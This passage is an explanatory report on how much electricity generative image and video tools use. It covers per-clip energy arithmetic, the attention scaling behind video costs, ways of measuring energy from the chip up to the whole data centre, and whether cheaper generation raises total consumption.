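# The Energy Use of Generative Video and Image Tools, and Whether Cheaper Generation Raises the Total

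## What is being asked, and what must be known first?

Generative image and video tools are programs that produce a picture or a short video clip from a request in ordinary words. Many can also alter an existing photograph or clip. For most users, the work happens in a data centre, a building full of computers, and the phone or laptop only displays the result. People now make billions of these images a week, so the public is arguing about how much electricity this uses and whether cheaper generation will increase it.

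### The tools and how people reach them

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, makes still images. People create 4 billion images a week through ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and its service for developers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI made the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.5, available to ChatGPT users on every tier, including the free one (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026).

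Google's current video generator, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, makes clips of three to fifteen seconds. According to Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, anyone can generate fifteen-second clips at no extra charge in Google Vids, a video editor, and free users can also direct scenes in Flow, another Google tool. Using the model in the Gemini chatbot app requires a Google AI Ultra subscription. Developers pay to use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive clips. McNeal (2026), in *Google's Omni video generator is now free to try in Vids*, reported that Google opened the generator in Vids to anyone with a personal account in September. Earlier in 2026, Google had kept it behind subscription plans, with only limited access for free users.

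Smaller companies tend to ration use. Runway, another video generator, gives new users enough free credits for about ten seconds of footage, according to Botmonster Tech's *Best AI video tools 2026* (2026), a blogger's roundup. By contrast, the Chinese company Alibaba publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) of its model Wan, so anyone with a good enough graphics card can run it at home as often as they like. The electricity this uses is recorded on the household's own meter and isn't included in any data-centre statistic.

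### Watts and watt-hours

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts (W). Energy is the total amount it uses over time. The most convenient unit of energy for a single picture or clip is the watt-hour (Wh), which is what a one-watt device uses in an hour. A 100-watt television running for an hour uses 100 Wh, as does a 2,000-watt kettle running for three minutes, so both add the same amount to the electricity bill.

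A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on most household bills, is a thousand watt-hours. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is a thousand kWh, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kWh. *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), a study by the climate consultancy the Carbon Trust, estimates that seven American households use roughly 70 MWh a year, which is 10,000 kWh each, or about 27 kWh a day. The BBC, Netflix, Sky and Spotify paid for the study. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks the world's energy use, puts the consumption of all data centres at 485 TWh in 2025, as much as about 48 million such households use in a year.

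Comparisons with households can confuse power with energy. The IEA expects that by 2027 a single server rack, a cabinet of computers the size of a large refrigerator, could have a peak power demand equal to that of 65 households. Engineers can use that figure to decide how thick the cables must be, but calculating energy use also requires knowing how long the rack runs and how hard. Multiplying the peak by the hours in a year would overestimate the rack's energy use, since the load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second.

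The IEA also finds that a simple text query typically uses less electricity than a television does in the few seconds the query takes. If an answer takes ten seconds, a 100-watt television would use about 0.28 Wh in that time, and the query would typically use less. Comparing the query with an evening's viewing would make its electricity use look far smaller.

### Training, inference and the building around them

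Developers first train a model by running a very large collection of examples through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs are good enough. Running the finished model to produce an output is called inference, and it happens for every request. Many image and video tools use diffusion models, which start from random noise during inference and remove a little of it in each of many passes.

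Inference uses electricity for every item generated, but training electricity is already spent when the first user arrives, so the analyst has to decide how to divide it among the items. Suppose that training a video model took 1,000 MWh and that each clip takes 100 Wh at inference (both figures are invented). Training adds 100 Wh per clip if the model makes 10 million clips, which doubles the figure, but only 1 Wh if it makes a billion. The Carbon Trust estimated the lifecycle emissions of a 5.4-second clip at 720p resolution, on the American grid, at between 50 and 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. It attributed most of that range to the size of the training emissions and the way of allocating them.

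Any statement about energy per item needs a measurement boundary, which is a list of the equipment and activities whose electricity it counts. Training may fall inside or outside the boundary, as may several layers of hardware.

The innermost layer is the accelerator, a chip for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw computer games. Accelerators sit in servers alongside ordinary processors, memory and network equipment, and the servers are stacked in racks that fill the data centre. The industry packs this equipment ever more tightly. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects a further fourfold rise by 2027. Practically all the electricity the servers use ends up as heat, as much per rack as 30 gas boilers give off, and the cooling equipment that removes it also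 uses electricity.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures that last layer. It is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean that cooling, lighting and power conversion used no electricity. At a PUE of 1.2, for example, a clip that needs 100 Wh at the servers needs 120 Wh at the building's meter. A data centre with a low PUE has little overhead relative to its computing, but it can still use a lot of electricity. The ratio does not measure how much computing is done, and servers idling while they wait for requests still count as computing equipment.

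### The identity

One piece of arithmetic organises everything else:

total energy = number of items × energy per item

In symbols, E = N × e. This is true by definition, so the disputes are about the numbers that go into it.

Coca-Cola's 2025 holiday advertisement makes a good test case. It runs for a minute, and according to its creators it took 70,000 AI-generated clips. The Carbon Trust cites an estimate by the climate writer Ketan Joshi that the clips used 70 MWh, which works out at 1,000 Wh each. It then tried 90 Wh a clip, a figure from measurements that Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni published in 2025 for clips of 5.4 seconds. On that figure the total is 6.3 MWh. Both calculations use the same number of clips, so the elevenfold gap comes entirely from the energy per item. (Carbon is one more multiplication, by the emissions of the local grid. Joshi's figure was 27 tonnes; the Carbon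 Trust's alternative gives 2.6.)

Counting the items takes as much care. If every clip ran for 5.4 seconds, the makers generated 105 hours of footage to get one minute of film. Someone who counted only finished videos would have recorded one item.

For example, a tool's users might make a million clips a month at 100 Wh each, and its engineers might then find a way to halve the energy per clip.

| | Clips a month | Energy per clip | Total a month |
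|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 million | 100 Wh | 100 MWh |
| After, if use grows by half | 1.5 million | 50 Wh | 75 MWh |
| After, if use doubles | 2 million | 50 Wh | 100 MWh |
| After, if use triples | 3 million | 50 Wh | 150 MWh |

The engineering is identical in the last three rows, but the total falls, stays the same or rises depending on how much use grows. If energy per item drops to a fraction f of its old value, the total drops only if use grows by less than a factor of 1/f. For example, if energy per item halves, the total drops only if use less than doubles.

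For AI as a whole, the IEA reports that the energy used for a given task has lately fallen at least tenfold each year, and that major providers' active users tripled over the past year. These two changes alone would have cut AI's electricity use to less than a third of its previous level. Yet consumption by AI-focused data centres, the IEA's term for sites with large numbers of accelerator servers, rose by 50 per cent in 2025. Training accounts for some of the difference, and each user may also be asking for more. The IEA also points to a shift towards video generation, long chains of reasoning and AI agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

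That last point makes "an item" an inconsistent unit, as Google's November release shows. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, announced prices 30 per cent lower, and Google Cloud had listed an earlier Omni Flash model at $0.10 per second of video. A ten-second clip drops from $1.00 to $0.70. But the same release raised the maximum length from ten seconds to fifteen, so the longest clip a developer can order now costs $1.05, up from $1.00. Price is a poor guide to energy use, since companies set prices for many reasons. But if the energy per second had also fallen by 30 per cent, a maximum-length clip would use 5 per cent more energy than before.

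### Three questions that run together

Arguments about the energy use of AI images and video may be about any of three questions, and people often present an answer to one as an answer to another.

One is the energy used per item, e in the identity. It is contested mainly because the companies that run the most popular tools publish so little. The Carbon Trust asked all the leading developers of video models for data or methods and received no substantive response. Besides secrecy, it pointed to the lack of an agreed way to measure energy use, which means a company that publishes first risks an unfair comparison with a rival that counts differently. Some firms could not answer even if they wanted to. Leonardo, for example, sells access to other developers' models, including Google's Veo, and an intermediary like that may have no energy data from the data centres that run them. Outside researchers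 instead measure open models such as Wan, which they can run on their own hardware. How well those models represent Google's or OpenAI's is a matter of judgement.

Neither a small e nor a large N is enough to determine the total energy use. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search in the world, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres consume today. Whether the total for images and clips is also small depends on how many are made, and there is little data on that. There are no comprehensive statistics on how often, or how intensively, people use AI. OpenAI's weekly figure covers only its own images, and no count includes the clips that hobbyists make with Wan at home.

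The remaining question, whether cheaper generation itself raises the total, is the hardest because it is about cause. Economists use the term rebound effect for greater efficiency leading to more use, which eats into the saving. Even if someone had perfect monthly records of both factors, and energy per clip fell while the total climbed, the records would not establish that the first trend caused the second. The pictures also got better over those months, and companies put the tools where people already were. Google, for example, announced in *Introducing Gemini Omni* that it was placing its first Omni model in YouTube Shorts. To isolate the effect of cheaper generation, one would need to know how many clips people would have made if the cost had stayed the same, which nobody can observe directly.

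Free access complicates the matter further, because the price can't fall for someone who already pays nothing. A person who makes clips in Google Vids paid nothing in both September and November, but the maximum clip length changed. A saving in the data centre affects users like this only if the company passes it on in some other form, by opening a tool to more people or relaxing its limits. A company can also withdraw a tool. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close its video app Sora, which was taking up a significant amount of computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*.

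## Why does a video take so much more energy than a picture or a text answer?

A video takes more energy mainly because the chip has to do far more arithmetic. A typical video generator processes the whole clip at once, and does so dozens of times. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the electricity that recent Nvidia chips used to run 46 models. An ordinary chat answer took 184 joules on average, or about 0.05 Wh. A clip took between 7 and 320 Wh depending on the model, roughly ten to a hundred times as much as a picture.

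### From a request to a clip

The best-documented example is Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a small, 1.3-billion-weight version of Alibaba's open model Wan. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, chose it because it was the most downloaded text-to-video model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They counted the arithmetic operations in each part of the model.

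Generation starts with a text encoder, a separate network that turns the request into 512 lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The encoder pads short requests with blanks and cuts off long ones, so a ten-word request takes as much energy as a hundred-word one.

Next, the program fills a block with random numbers. The block represents the future clip in compressed form, with one position for every 8 × 8 pixels and every four frames. A large network then estimates which part of the block is noise and removes some of it. Developers train the network by adding noise to real footage and having it recover the original. The early steps settle the layout and the later ones fill in detail. Wan takes 50 steps by default. At each step the program runs the network twice, once with the request and once without, and uses the difference to make the clip follow the request more closely. This technique,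 called classifier-free guidance, brings the total to 100 network passes per clip.

Finally, a decoder expands the cleaned-up block into full-size frames. The encoder and decoder each run once per clip, so they add little. Image models work the same way without the time dimension, and *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (Iyengar, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that denoising accounts for over 90 per cent of their arithmetic even with only ten steps.

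The Carbon Trust points out that a given model uses no more energy to generate a complex scene than a simple one. This is because the network performs the same operations whatever values it processes.

### Tokens and attention

Wan's denoising network is a transformer, the type of network that also runs chatbots. Transformers work on tokens, which are the pieces into which a program cuts its material. For a chatbot, a token is a word or part of a word. For Wan, it is a small block of video 16 pixels high, 16 pixels wide and four frames deep. Delavande and colleagues give the number of tokens, ℓ, as

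ℓ = (1 + T/4) × (H/16) × (W/16)

where T is the number of frames and H and W are the height and width in pixels. The added 1 is there because the model compresses the opening frame separately. For 81 frames (5.4 seconds at 15 frames per second) at 720 × 1280 pixels, the formula gives

(1 + 81/4) × 45 × 80 = 21.25 × 3,600 = 76,500 tokens

(The real model can't have a quarter of a slice. It uses 21 slices, which makes 75,600 tokens, about 1 per cent fewer.)

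Each token is a list of 2,048 numbers, which the transformer adjusts in 32 successive layers. Much of the work in a layer handles one token at a time, so it doubles when the number of tokens doubles. Attention scales differently because it moves information between tokens. If a red ball rolls across the picture, the patches that show it in the last frame have to match the patches that show it in the first. To match them, the layer calculates a relevance score for every pair of tokens, then updates each token with a mixture of information from all of them, weighted by the scores.

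The computation required for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. Three tokens need nine scores, and six need 36. With 76,500 tokens, the model computes about 5.85 billion scores in each of 32 layers on each of 100 passes.

Adding up the operation counts that Delavande and colleagues give for the transformer, and dropping the constants, leaves a simple rule:

energy ∝ S × ℓ × (ℓ + 14,848)

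S is the number of denoising steps, and it multiplies everything else because each step runs the same network over the same tokens. Half the steps therefore take half the energy. Inside the brackets, ℓ represents the work of computing attention scores, and 14,848 represents all the work that grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. At 76,500 tokens, the attention scores account for 84 per cent of the total.

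### What doubling does

Doubling the length to 162 frames gives 149,400 tokens and, by the rule, 3.5 times the energy. Doubling both height and width quadruples the tokens and multiplies the energy by 14. Delavande and colleagues quote rounder figures, 4 and 16, which are the increases you would get if energy grew exactly with the square of the token count. In the table, the 78.8 Wh for the standard clip is their measurement at the chip, and the other rows are calculated from it using the rule.

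| Clip | Tokens | Relative energy | Chip energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 frames, 720 × 1280, 50 steps | 76,500 | 1 | 79 Wh |
| Half the steps | 76,500 | 0.5 | 39 Wh |
| Twice the frames | 149,400 | 3.5 | 280 Wh |
| Twice the height and width | 306,000 | 14 | 1,100 Wh |
| Twice the frames, height and width | 597,600 | 52 | 4,100 Wh |

The clip in the fourth row would use as much electricity as a 100-watt television running for 11 hours.

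Energy grows approximately with the square of the number of pixels. Saying that it grows "with the square of the resolution" can mislead, because resolution may also mean the height of the picture. The Carbon Trust used the same model to estimate that the chips use 381 Wh to generate an eight-second clip at 24 frames per second in 720p, and 1,847 Wh in 1080p. The 1080p clip has 1.5 times the height and 2.25 times the pixels, and takes 4.8 times the energy.

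Frame rate also matters, because the formula uses the number of frames, not the length in seconds. The Carbon Trust's clip lasts 1.5 times as long as Wan's standard clip but has 2.4 times as many frames.

### Pictures and text answers by the same arithmetic

A single frame at 720 × 1280 is 3,600 tokens. According to the rule, the 81-frame clip takes about 105 times as much energy as one still picture from the same model. Making 81 unrelated stills would take 81 times as much, so the clip uses about 30 per cent more energy per frame than separate stills. The difference is small because compressing four frames into one slice avoids most of the energy that attention across time would add. It grows with length, though, and at 162 frames each frame takes as much energy as 2.3 stills. Commercial image tools run other models, often larger ones with their own step counts, so the gap between two products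 can be wider or narrower than this.

A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, running its network once for each and storing intermediate results so that it doesn't repeat earlier work. The average chat answer that Chung and colleagues measured was 717 tokens long. To make one clip, Wan has to process 76,500 tokens 100 times, which adds up to 7.65 million tokens, or over ten thousand times as many. The energy gap is smaller than that because chatbots usually have many more weights, so each token takes more energy.

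Chatbots also save energy because one chip can serve hundreds of conversations at once. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. Batching saves almost no energy for video, since one clip is enough to keep a chip busy. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which the energy per clip varied by only 3.3 per cent across batches of one to four clips.

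Large, well-optimised text services use a median of 0.31 Wh per query, according to *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*. Wan's standard clip takes as much energy at the chip as about 250 such queries. The gap narrows when a chatbot reasons at length before answering. Chung and colleagues measured an average of 1.3 Wh for hard science questions, 25 times the figure for ordinary chat.

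### Testing the arithmetic

Delavande and colleagues checked their predictions on a single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre accelerator, with no other jobs running. They changed one setting at a time and measured five runs of each configuration after two warm-up runs.

| Setting varied | Range | Held fixed | Mean error, energy | Mean error, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 256 × 256 to 3520 × 1980 pixels | 81 frames, 50 steps | 11.6% | 14.0% |
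| Length | 4 to 100 frames | 720 × 1280, 50 steps | 6.6% | 10.5% |
| Denoising steps | 1 to 200 | 720 × 1280, 81 frames | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The test that produced these errors isn't fully independent of the data. Converting operations into seconds requires the chip's actual speed, and Delavande and colleagues estimated from their own measurements that Wan reaches 45.6 per cent of the chip's theoretical peak of 989 trillion operations per second. But this single constant scales every prediction by the same factor, so it can't make a rule with the wrong shape fit the data. Predicted energy rises about 3,000-fold across the resolution test, and a mean error of 12 per cent over that range strongly supports the shape of the rule, at least for this model.

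Converting time into energy is simpler. The H100 draws at most about 700 W, and it stays close to that limit throughout generation. The standard clip took 410 seconds:

700 W × 410 s = 287,000 joules ≈ 80 Wh

The chip's measured energy use for the smaller model's clip was 78.8 Wh, and the processor and memory around it used another 12 Wh or so, giving the figure of 90 Wh per clip. The calculation also comes close for the larger version of Wan, with 14 billion weights, where 1,875 seconds at 700 W comes to 365 Wh against a measured 360 Wh.

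Multiplying power by time works this well only when the chip's arithmetic speed limits the computation. A chip that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory draws less than its full power. Delavande and colleagues calculate that attention on an H100 stops being limited by memory at about 295 tokens, a tiny fraction of what any clip needs. But for another open model, LTX-Video, they report 3.16 Wh in 9.7 seconds. That implies an average of about 1,170 W from a 700 W chip, so at least one of the reported energy and time figures must be wrong.

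Iyengar and colleagues separately ran four image models on three other types of Nvidia chip, at sizes from 256 × 256 to 1024 × 1024 pixels and with 10 to 50 steps. They found that energy use rose almost in proportion to the number of operations. This supports the general approach, but tests on image models can't show whether energy use grows quadratically with clip length.

### Where the quadratic rule weakens

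For small or short clips, most of the work grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The work of computing the scores grows with the square of that number, and in Wan's small version it overtakes the rest at 14,848 tokens. A 720 × 1280 clip passes that threshold after about 12 frames, less than a second of footage, while a 256 × 256 clip takes about 230 frames, or 15 seconds at Wan's frame rate. Doubling the length of an 81-frame clip at 256 × 256 therefore multiplies the energy by about 2.5, not 3.5. The threshold also rises with the width of the model, which is the length of the list of numbers for each token. A model twice as wide would reach it at about 29,000 tokens.

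Developers can also switch to windowed attention, which scores each token only against a limited neighbourhood, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens. If Wan compared each token with 18,000 others, about five slices of video, instead of all 76,500, the standard clip would take about 28 Wh by the same operation counts, and doubling its length would slightly less than double the energy. The video may be less consistent, because objects far apart in time would no longer influence each other directly.

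Some models generate frames in groups, with each new group drawing on the earlier ones. If the model uses only a fixed number of earlier frames, every group takes the same energy and the total grows in proportion to the video's length. If it uses all of them, each group takes more energy than the one before, and the total still grows roughly with the square of the length. Delavande and colleagues tested the scaling only on a model that attends to the whole clip, so their rule may not hold for these designs.

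Even when the design is the same, companies run their models more efficiently than Delavande and colleagues did with public code. Wan's developers describe storing and reusing intermediate results, which can make generation up to 1.62 times faster, and using lower-precision arithmetic, which can make it about 1.27 times faster. Other developers train models to need fewer denoising steps.

Coignion and colleagues tried to allow for all this. They refitted the rule with a quadratic, a linear and a constant term, and it gave 366 Wh for an eight-second 720p clip at 24 frames per second. An outside estimate for Seedance 1.5, a commercial model from ByteDance, was 102 Wh for the same clip, so they scaled every prediction down to 28 per cent of its original value. These optimisations save proportionally more as the number of tokens grows, so the scaled rule overstates the energy of long, high-resolution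 clips. Coignion and colleagues therefore think their energy figures for the clips of 2030 are probably too high.

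## How is the energy of one generated item measured?

The 78.8 Wh for Wan's standard clip came from a sensor on the graphics chip. This is the easiest reading to take, but it leaves out the energy used by everything else involved in making the clip. Engineers can also read the processor and memory, meter the whole server, or add up the electricity used by every machine behind a product and divide by the number of requests. The wider methods count more of the energy, but fewer people have the access to use them.

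### The sensor on the chip

Nvidia's data-centre chips measure their own electricity use. The incoming current passes through a small resistor on the circuit board, and the voltage across it gives the size of the current. Software can read either the power in watts or a running total of energy. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the running total because the power figure is a one-second average, which smooths out shorter changes.

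In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) checked the power readings of more than 70 Nvidia chips against an external meter. The error was about 5 per cent, or 35 W at 700 W, compared with the 5 W stated in Nvidia's documentation. On the H100 and the older A100, the reading also covers only a quarter of the running time, and the chip may draw far more or less power in the gaps. One program that ran for a third of a second on an A100 appeared to draw anything from 80 to 200 W.

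The gaps between samples matter little for Wan's clip, since the H100 ran near full power for 410 seconds and its power draw during the gaps was probably similar. They matter more for an image model that finishes in under a second. The 5 per cent error applies to both, and puts the clip between 75 and 83 Wh. Delavande and colleagues' five runs agreed to within about 0.1 Wh, but this shows only that the measurement is repeatable, since a sensor that reads 5 per cent high would probably do so every time.

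### Adding the processor and memory

Delavande and colleagues measured energy with CodeCarbon, a free program that researchers add to their code. By default, it samples power every 15 seconds and adds up the energy. It uses Nvidia's sensor for the graphics chip. For the main processor, it uses the manufacturer's energy counter if it can access one, and otherwise estimates from the processor's rated power.

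The memory figure is a rule of thumb. The program estimates the number of memory modules from the total capacity, then assigns 5 W to each of the first four and slightly less to each of the others. According to CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, neither the 5 W nor the reductions have a source in the code. The program assigns 38 W to both a server with 128 GB of memory and one with 1,024 GB.

The published results match that number. Delavande and colleagues give 4.3 Wh for memory over 410 seconds, and 19.8 Wh over 1,875 seconds for the larger Wan model. Both work out to 38 W, so the memory figure is just a constant multiplied by the running time. For the first clip, memory makes up only 5 per cent of the 90 Wh, so even a large error in it would hardly change the total.

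CodeCarbon's omissions matter more. It ignores disks, network equipment, fans and power-supply losses, and it assumes a PUE of 1.0, meaning no energy for cooling, unless the user enters another value. For *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) plugged a workstation into a household energy meter and ran 50 image-recognition and language models. CodeCarbon's figures were consistently 20 to 30 per cent below the meter's. If the same were true of Wan's clip, it would have used 113 to 129 Wh at the socket.

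The size of the shortfall depends on the machine, though. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) compared CodeCarbon with wattmeters on three systems, and CodeCarbon's estimates ranged from 80 to 102 per cent of the metered energy.

### Metering the whole server

Many servers have a small controller that reports their total power draw. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, combined these readings with the graphics chip and processor counters on a server with two of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips. While a language model worked through coding tasks, the server drew 1,406 W on average. The two graphics chips used 785 W, the processors 333 W and the memory 14 W. The other 274 W went to fans, power conversion and smaller parts. Across all the workloads tested, the graphics chips' sensors missed 41 to 45 per cent of the server's energy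 use.

Applying that percentage to Wan's clip would give 134 to 143 Wh, which is probably too much. Wan's H100 drew close to 700 W, while the chips that Luo and colleagues tested drew about 400 W each. The rest of their server drew nearly the same power however busy the chips were, 523 W at one request a second and 573 W at sixteen, so that part's energy use depends more on running time than on the chips' power. One chip's share, half of 573 W, comes to 33 Wh over 410 seconds. Adding that to the chip's own energy brings the clip to about 111 Wh.

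*Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) tested simple regression for predicting a system's total energy from the chip reading alone. The average error was 28 to 44 per cent, depending on the language model, which is another reason to distrust a single multiplier.

A server meter doesn't measure the energy used by data center cooling or by machines kept on standby for surges in demand. It also gives one total for the whole server, so if several people's requests run at once, someone has to decide how to divide that total among them.

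### Counting a whole fleet

A company that runs its own data centres can measure these missing parts. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, did this for text prompts in Google's Gemini app:

1. They listed every model that serves the app, including the ones that classify and route prompts.
2. They identified the machines running those models and measured the power at each machine's power supply.
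3. They recorded how long each machine was assigned to the job, and how much of that time it sat idle.
4. They multiplied the energy by the PUE of the site.
5. They divided the total by the number of prompts over the same period, a day or longer.

The median prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh:

| Part | Energy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
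| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and other building overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

For comparison, Elsworth and colleagues calculated the figure with a typical benchmark's method, counting only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres, and got 0.10 Wh.

This figure covers only text, not images or video, and it leaves out training, the networks outside Google's data centres and the user's own device.

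Google also calculated the median in an unusual way. It ranked its models by average energy per prompt and found the one that handled the middle prompt. The 0.24 Wh is that model's average. Google chose the median because a small share of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy and would pull up the mean. The median is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but E = N × e requires the mean, so multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts will probably give a total that is too low.

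Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because they have neither the power readings nor the prompt counts. The result also goes out of date quickly, since Google reports that energy per prompt fell 33-fold over the preceding year.

### One clip, step by step

The table below gives the energy use of Wan's standard clip as the measurement boundary widens one layer at a time. Nobody has measured all the layers for a video model, so most of the steps use ratios from other sources. The low case uses CodeCarbon's processor and memory figures. The high case assumes the same ratio of processor and memory energy to chip energy as in Google's breakdown. Both cases add 12 per cent for idle machines, Google's ratio for text, and use a PUE of 1.1. Training adds a tenth of the running energy in the low case and an amount equal to the running energy in the high case, the two ends of the range the Carbon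 Trust used. The carbon figures assume the Carbon Trust's American grid average of 410 grams per kWh.

| What the figure includes | Low case | High case | Low, CO2e | High, CO2e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chip | 79 Wh | 79 Wh | 32 g | 32 g |
| + processor and memory | 91 Wh | 113 Wh | 37 g | 46 g |
| + idle reserve machines | 101 Wh | 126 Wh | 42 g | 52 g |
| + cooling and building (PUE 1.1) | 112 Wh | 139 Wh | 46 g | 57 g |
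| + a share of training | 123 Wh | 278 Wh | 50 g | 114 g |
| + a share of manufacturing | – | – | 53 g | 120 g |

Manufacturing has no watt-hour entry because its energy, some of which comes from fuel, is used in mines and chip factories. The Carbon Trust counts manufacturing as carbon emissions instead, at 5 per cent of the total on the American grid.

The high case for the server looks more realistic to me than the low one would be, but that is a judgement about

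 how closely a text server resembles a video one. It does agree with the 111 Wh that follows from the power readings by Luo and colleagues, and with the lower end of Fischer's correction. The idle share is shakier. A chatbot has to answer within seconds, so Google keeps spare machines ready. People already wait minutes for a clip, so a video service could queue requests and keep fewer machines in reserve.

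Analysts often skip these steps and multiply the chip's energy by a single number. The Carbon Trust uses about 1.3 to cover the other computing equipment and the building. AI Energy Score, a public ranking of models, suggests adding 30 per cent for the processor and memory and then applying a PUE of 1.2, for a total of 1.56. Google's breakdown implies 1.72, and *MIT Technology Review* doubled the chip figure. These multipliers give 102, 123, 136 and 158 Wh for Wan's clip, all from the same sensor reading.

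### Why a benchmark can differ from real use

A benchmark on one dedicated chip can land above or below what a company uses to make a similar item.

Errors in measuring the energy of text generation are usually overestimates. AI Energy Score runs one request at a time, which Elsworth and colleagues expect to raise the energy per prompt because much of the chip goes unused. They also found that two benchmarks with different methods gave figures that differed by a factor of six for the same language model. When Luo and colleagues raised the load on their server from one request a second to sixteen, the energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2. Google's own figure for text is 10 to 100 times lower than many published ones.

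Batching saves almost no energy for video, and newer hardware saves little. Chung and colleagues compared Nvidia's H100 with the newer B200 under the same time limits. The B200 cut energy by a median of 35 per cent for text and 15 per cent for images, but only 4 per cent for video. If a benchmark of a video model overstates the energy used in production, its settings are the more likely reason. A company that had trained its model to need ten denoising steps instead of Wan's 50 would use about a fifth of the energy.

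Other differences can make commercial services use more energy than the benchmarks. A benchmark chip works throughout the test, but a production chip also spends time waiting for requests. The service may run extra models to screen prompts, and the Carbon Trust argues that their energy should count too. Most importantly, the commercial model may be much larger than the open one. The 14-billion-weight version of Wan uses 4.6 times as much chip energy as the 1.3-billion-weight version at the same settings. Outsiders who don't know a closed model's size can't tell which version is the better stand-in. So Google's low figure for text is not evidence that commercial video also uses far less energy than the benchmarks.

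### Per clip, per second or per megapixel-frame

The same model can look efficient or wasteful depending on the unit. Energy per clip is easy to understand but doesn't account for length, frame rate or resolution. Energy per second of video accounts for length but not frame rate or resolution. Energy per megapixel-frame (a million pixels in one frame) accounts for all three. The table applies each unit to the small version of Wan, using the chip energy that Delavande and colleagues measured for the first clip and the Carbon Trust's estimates for the other two.

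| Clip | Per clip | Per second | Per megapixel-frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 s, 15 frames per second, 720p | 79 Wh | 15 Wh | 1.1 Wh |
| 8 s, 24 frames per second, 720p | 381 Wh | 48 Wh | 2.2 Wh |
| 8 s, 24 frames per second, 1080p | 1,847 Wh | 231 Wh | 4.6 Wh |

From the top row to the bottom, the energy per clip rises 23-fold, the energy per second 16-fold and the energy per megapixel-frame a little over fourfold. The energy per megapixel-frame rises because attention makes energy use grow faster than the number of pixels.

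The Carbon Trust tried the megapixel-frame and rejected it for this reason. It proposes that companies report emissions for a fully specified clip: five seconds at 720p, 30 frames per second and 50 denoising steps, with further figures for 1080p and 2160p. Fixing the resolution and length makes sense because a viewer can see both, but fixing the number of steps is harder to justify. Users often can't find out how many steps a tool takes, and a model that needs only four would not fit a scheme built around 50, even though reducing the number of steps is one of the main ways to save energy.

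### Sharing out the training energy

The Carbon Trust estimates that Wan's standard clip emits 49 to 88 g CO2e, and the width of that range is mostly due to training. Running the model takes about 102 Wh, including the other equipment and cooling, producing 42 g on the American grid. Training adds 4 to 42 g, assuming its emissions are 0.1 to 1.0 times those of running the model, and manufacturing adds 2 to 4 g.

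The range of 0.1 to 1.0 is a guess, because no study has measured training emissions for video models. The evidence from text models falls inside it. For two Google language models, training emissions were roughly 0.4 to 0.7 times inference emissions. Meta reported dividing its AI power capacity 10:20:70 among experiments, training and inference, so experiments and training together received 0.43 times as much as inference.

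For an open model the range can be far wider. The Carbon Trust estimated the training share for people who run Wan on their own computers, assuming training emissions of 50 to 500 tonnes, 16,800 to 420,000 users, and 250 to 1,000 clips per user a year. The share ranged from 0.001 to 1.28 kg per kWh of use. On the American grid, the low end is less than 1 per cent of the emissions from running the model, and the high end is about three times those emissions.

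The analyst also has to choose how to divide the training energy among clips of different sizes. Suppose training a model took 290 MWh, and the model makes a million clips at 100 Wh each and a million larger ones at 480 Wh each (all invented figures). Dividing the training energy equally adds 145 Wh to each clip, for totals of 245 and 625 Wh. Dividing it in proportion to running energy adds 50 per cent to each clip, for totals of 150 and 720 Wh. The Carbon Trust prefers the proportional method because an equal split shifts some of the large clips' share of training energy onto small ones, which would give users less reason to choose a lower resolution.

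The choice of method depends on the purpose. An estimate of the industry's total electricity use should include all the energy used for training, counted once. An estimate of how much one more clip adds to that total should leave out training that has already happened, but account for any new model the company trains because of demand for clips.

The share of a clip's carbon footprint that comes from manufacturing the hardware is uncertain too. The Carbon Trust assumed 5 per cent for video on the American grid, but found shares of 11 to 34 per cent in four studies of language models. The share also rises as the grid gets cleaner. For the same hardware, it is 25 per cent on the French grid, where each unit of electricity causes less than a sixth of the emissions it does in America.

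### Proposed standards

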